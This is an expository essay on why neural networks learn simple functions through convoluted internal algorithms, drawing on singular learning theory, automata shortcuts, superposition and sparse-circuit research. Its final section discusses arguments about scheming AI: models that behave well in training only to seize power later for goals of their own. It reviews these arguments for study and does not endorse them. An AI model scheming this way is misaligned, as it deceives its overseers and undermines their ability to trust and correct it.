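In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. The models almost always proposed legal turns. The researchers then checked whether these turns fitted any coherent map. If two routes end at the same junction, for example, the same turns should be legal after both, but the models often treated such routes differently. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted the models' turns, it contained impossible streets that ran across others. Closing 1% of the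 streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

A model with the right map could plan a detour. These models had learned a function that agreed with the map on ordinary routes but was more complicated than the map, because it treated the same place differently depending on the route taken to reach it. The researchers also applied their test to two Othello models. The one trained on random games did well, and the one trained on championship games did badly. Random games cover many more kinds of position, so the training data may explain part of the difference.

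In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict orbits in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation accounts for all of these orbits. The researchers then trained the model further on a small amount of data to predict the forces on the planets, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The formula was not Newton's law, and it changed when they used a different set of solar systems.

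This suggests that the model had learned to continue orbits without learning the law behind them. The test is indirect, because the extra training might not have brought out what the model had already learned. But if Newton's law had been the easiest function for this model to learn from a few examples of forces, the search should have found it.

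## Why a simple function can be computed in a convoluted way

The training loss depends only on a network's outputs, so it doesn't favour a tidy algorithm over an untidy one that gives the same answers. Weight decay does distinguish between them, but it penalises large weights rather than disorder. Training can therefore favour simple functions and still produce convoluted algorithms for computing them. Researchers have several explanations for why this happens, and more than one could apply to the same network.

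### Untidy solutions may be more numerous

P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, so it includes every region of weight space in which the network computes f. Suppose a function has one straightforward implementation and 1,000 convoluted ones, and each fills a region of the same volume. Among random networks that compute the function, only 1 in 1,001 will use the straightforward implementation. The convoluted implementations also make the function about 1,000 times as probable as a function with a single region of that size. A function may therefore be probable largely because it has many convoluted implementations.

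A tidy algorithm may well occupy a larger region of weight space, though, because the weights it doesn't use can take almost any value. If every weight in use has to be right to one part in 100, an algorithm that uses 20 weights fills 100⁻²⁰ of the space, and one that uses 25 fills 100⁻²⁵. It would take ten billion of the 25-weight implementations to fill as much space as one 20-weight implementation.

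Whether the untidy regions take up more of parameter space than the tidy ones therefore depends on both their number and their size. Sampling random networks can't settle this, because it shows only which function each network computes.

### What singular learning theory measures

Singular learning theory, founded by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how much each region counts once there are data. Its setting is Bayesian. Draw weights at random, work out the probability that the network gives to the n training examples, and average over all draws. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of that average, so a low F means that good weights are easy to hit. Watanabe proved that, for large n,

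F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss of the best weights and λ is the learning coefficient. The full formula also subtracts (m − 1) log log n, where m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and leaves a remainder that doesn't grow with n.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) describes the local version, which considers only weights near one solution, as a volume scaling exponent. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Three examples with two weights, a and b, illustrate this.

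| Loss above the minimum | Weights for which it is below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | a disc with area πε | 1 |
| a² | a strip of width 2√ε | ½ |
| (ab)² | a cross along both axes, with area of order √ε × log(1/ε) | ½ (m = 2) |

Making ε 100 times smaller makes the disc 100 times smaller but the strip only 10 times smaller, because b is free to vary in the strip. The third row is the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues when the correct output is always zero.

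If each of the d weights matters separately, λ is d/2. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), λ is lower whenever the best weights form a curve or a surface instead of isolated points. That is why *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as an effective parameter count.

The formula implies a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.101 and a λ of 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 30. With 10,000 examples, F is about 1,102 for A and 1,276 for B, so A is far more probable. With a million examples, F is about 101,138 for A and 100,414 for B, so B is more probable. B overtakes A at about 250,000 examples.

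Marty and colleagues found the same kind of switch with description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects the two ideas by extending description length to networks in which many weight settings compute the same thing, a case the classical theory excludes. If the model can represent the true source of the data, some two-part code is only about λ log n longer than a code based on the source itself.

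This changes the result in the example with 1,001 regions. At equal loss, lowering λ by 1 makes a region n times as probable, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, a tidy region whose λ is lower by 1 would be ten times as probable as the 1,000 untidy ones combined, if the regions were otherwise alike.

A network with a low λ can still be hard for a person to read. In a two-layer linear network with output W₂W₁x, each hidden unit might carry one pattern. Replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹, for any invertible matrix R, leaves the output unchanged, but every hidden unit may now carry a mixture of patterns. The replacement stretches volumes in weight space by a fixed factor, which doesn't change the exponent, so the readable and scrambled networks have exactly the same local λ.

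Troiani and Murfet connect λ with programs. The Solomonoff distribution assigns each string the probability that a random program outputs it, as in Levin's coding theorem. For any statistical model that meets certain conditions, they construct one program that picks a random region of weight space, keeps narrowing it down, and generates each new data point from the weights at the region's centre. The probability this program assigns to any data is within a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2, of the Bayesian average. An upper bound on the length of the data's shortest description therefore includes a λ log n term.

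Since this is only an upper limit, a low λ guarantees a fairly short description, but a high λ doesn't rule one out. The program works by choosing weights at random, so its existence doesn't mean the network contains short, readable code.

The largest gap in the theory is whether this geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects, which *Math for AI safety* calls a central open question. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which proposed the local version as a measure of a single trained network, can also cite proofs only for the Bayesian setting. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) proves that if a short program generated the data, the network with the shortest description that fits the data will probably have a low test error, but gradient descent may find a different network.

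Watanabe's theorem also has technical limits. It assumes that the model's log-probabilities are analytic functions of the weights, a strong form of smoothness that ReLU networks lack, and it describes what happens as n grows. According to *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to learning programs, some of the smaller terms are likely to matter a great deal in that setting.

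### A fixed number of layers

Suppose a light receives 100 signals, each either "toggle" or "do nothing". The natural way to work out whether it ends up on is to update the answer after every signal. A transformer such as Othello-GPT can't run this loop in a single pass, because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer processes the whole sequence at once.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied what transformers do instead. An automaton has a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input:

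qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

The network reads all the inputs σ and must output the state after each one. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length. The network can combine inputs before computing any state, because each input is a function from states to states. One layer can merge neighbouring inputs into pairs, the next can merge the pairs into fours, and so on. Seven rounds of merging are enough for 100 inputs, since 2⁷ is 128.

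Many automata can be simulated with even fewer layers. For the light, attention can count the toggles in one step, and the MLP layer that follows can check whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues show that a fixed number of layers is enough for a large class of automata, called solvable, however long the sequence. The exceptions include automata that track rearrangements of five objects (the group S₅). If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a fixed number of layers of reasonable width will fail on long sequences for these automata.

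Liu and colleagues call these parallel solutions "shortcuts", meaning only that they take fewer layers than the loop takes steps. To test whether training produces them, they trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Automata in which the order of the inputs matters needed deeper networks, in line with the theory. In a task about moving along a line with walls at both ends, some attention heads located the most recent collision with a wall, much as in one of the proofs.

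The loop for the light is one short line of code, while the counting method needs a way to tell odd counts from even ones. Without a periodic activation function, the network has to memorise whether each count is odd or even. This makes the learned function fragile. Only about one in 60,000 random sequences of 100 signals contains more than 70 toggles, so the network has almost no chance to learn how to handle such counts. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of toggles, the transformers' accuracy fell, and it was lowest on counts that had been rare in training. It also fell sharply on longer sequences. LSTMs, which can run the loop, kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

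The researchers then let a transformer write down intermediate states and biased its attention towards recent ones. It learned the step-by-step method and stayed accurate on longer sequences. This is good evidence that a network's architecture influences the algorithm it learns, because the task was the same but the network could now run a loop.

But a parallel algorithm, such as counting, can be tidy, and the number of layers can't explain every untidy network. ARC's 432-weight network is recurrent, so it can run a loop, yet most of it remains unreadable. The tidy skull network fits into the same architecture as the untidy one.

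### Patches that training leaves in place

Gradient descent improves a network by making small changes to the existing weights. Once a rough rule handles most examples, the remaining error comes from the exceptions, so the next changes mostly correct those. In the two-weight equations of Saxe and colleagues, both weights grow at a rate proportional to the remaining error, s − ab. If a set of corrections has removed the error, no gradient is left to build a general rule that would replace them. The trained network may then be a series of corrections, each of which helped when it was added.

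This would explain leftovers such as the extra circles in Zhong and colleagues' modular addition network, and it fits the way Pythia gradually builds up arithmetic heuristics. Picbreeder's skull developed in a better order, with symmetry first.

Bayesian sampling has no training history, because it considers all weights at once. The researcher Zach Furman mentions this difference from gradient descent in the discussion of his essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026). He refers to the work on leaps by Abbe and colleagues, in which what a network learns first affects what it can learn next.

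Training does sometimes replace old solutions, as when weight decay removed the memorised answers from the modular addition networks. So the idea that patches stay applies best where regularisation is weak or no general rule has begun to form.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly circumstantial. A direct test would be to train networks on the same examples in different orders, wait until they all compute the same function, and compare their algorithms. Comparing the two skull networks comes closest to this, but they differed in more than the order of discoveries.

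### Neurons that serve many tasks

A language model that needs more concepts than it has neurons can store each concept as a combination of neurons, a scheme known as superposition. A single neuron then takes part in many unrelated computations. Each computation may be simple, but someone who looks at the neuron sees all of them at once.

Researchers can test this by making sharing harder. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

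The researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a set loss when every other component was frozen at its average value. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the model did not duplicate the circuit's computation.

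The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit.

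Another circuit determines whether to close one list bracket or two. It averages a signal for "open bracket" over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as a single bracket among 20. The full sparse model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake. The algorithm is compact, but it only approximates the intended function.

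*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, but that the same is not true of dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total model size, making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. Sharing neurons may therefore be an efficient use of hardware and space, even if it makes a network look disorderly.

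This is the only explanation that researchers have tested by changing the suspected cause in a language model, and circuits became much smaller, as predicted. But dense models may not contain the same small circuits in scrambled form, because restricting the weights may lead training to a different algorithm. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. This suggests that the two models share at least some structure.

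Some sparse circuits for the more complex tasks still spread concepts over several nodes that also served other functions. Competition between tasks also cannot explain the skull network's convoluted structure, because that network produced only one image.

### Programs in an unknown vocabulary

An algorithm may also look convoluted because nobody has found the right terms to describe it. Furman takes this possibility furthest, hypothesizing that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. By a program he means a solution built from small parts that each handle only a few inputs. Deep learning would then resemble Solomonoff's ideal learner, which considers every program and favours short ones, except that gradient descent would build its programs step by step.

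He relies on cases where researchers have found such programs, including the Fourier algorithm and image classifiers that detect cars by combining detectors for wheels and windows. He argues that disorder in other networks is weak evidence against the hypothesis, citing a study in which neuroscientific methods failed to explain a microprocessor running old video games. Disabling single transistors revealed little about the games, even though the chip was running programs.

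A reader objected in the comments that "short programs" should be "simple functions". All networks with the same architecture have the same number of weights, so as programs they are equally long. Generalisation depends only on the function, so a lookup table and a Fourier circuit that give the same answers for modular addition generalise equally well.

Furman replied that there is a level between the weights and the function, which he calls the effective program. He compares the architecture to a chip with a grid of reconfigurable parts. Every configuration takes the same number of bits to write down, but some produce much simpler circuits than others. Similarly, a network can have unused neurons or redundant weights. The effective program matters for training because two networks that compute the same function can have different gradients and so develop differently as training continues.

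The reader was right about generalisation and Furman was right about training, but together their points weaken the evidence for the hypothesis. If good generalisation requires only a simple function, then the fact that networks generalise can't show that they contain simple programs. Showing that requires examining the networks' internals. Furman also acknowledges that nobody has yet defined an effective program. Weights vary continuously, so a network that runs one program can be gradually changed into a network that runs another, with no clear point where the program switches. He hopes that singular learning theory will supply a definition.

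The hypothesis also needs to be limited to short programs that training can find. A pseudorandom function has a short program, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. Furman notes that the weights of a large enough network could implement such a function, so a Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power would find it quickly. Gradient descent can't find it in a reasonable time, or it would break modern cryptography.

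This explanation is hard to refute, because the missing vocabulary could always be one that nobody has tried. Individual cases can support it, as when Gurnee and colleagues replaced a long list of character-counting features with one curve. Researchers can also rule out particular vocabularies. For example, Kumar and colleagues redrew the untidy skull network along its principal components, and it still looked disorganised.

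### Predicting a model's goals from simplicity

Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming examines several arguments about the risks of advanced AI that use simplicity to predict what goals a model will acquire. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power later, for some goal of its own. Almost any long-term goal could motivate such behaviour, while a model that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal. One argument concludes from this that most models that do well in training are schemers. Another concludes that a schemer's goal can be simpler than a non-schemer's.

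The second argument depends on what Carlsmith calls parameter simplicity, because a goal is part of the learned algorithm. He suspects that goals differ little in simplicity, since a capable model already represents the relevant concepts and its goal only has to point to one of them. If a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, specifying one would take about 50 bits, or 14 weights at the storage rate measured by Morris and colleagues. Whether 50 bits matter depends on how training selects solutions. Under Bayesian sampling, a solution 50 bits simpler would be about 10¹⁵ times as probable. Gradient descent, which tends to follow the strongest signal, might not respond to the difference at all.

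In a 2024 essay, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised the argument that training is likely to produce a schemer because so many schemers are possible. They pointed out that the same reasoning would predict that networks always overfit, because far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and generalise. Networks do generalise, so counting possibilities as if they were equally likely is unreliable. Critics replied that one should count weight settings or programs instead of functions, and that such a count doesn't predict overfitting.

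That reply moves the argument to the volume of weight space, where P(f) and λ are the relevant measures. But P(f) adds up all the ways to compute a function, whatever goals they involve, and nobody knows how to measure how much of that volume corresponds to a given goal. Experiments on simple functions are only indirect evidence here. A schemer and an honest model may give the same outputs throughout training, but they compute different functions if the schemer would act differently when it saw an opportunity. To apply the experiments, one would have to show which of the two functions is simpler by a measure that training is known to favour.
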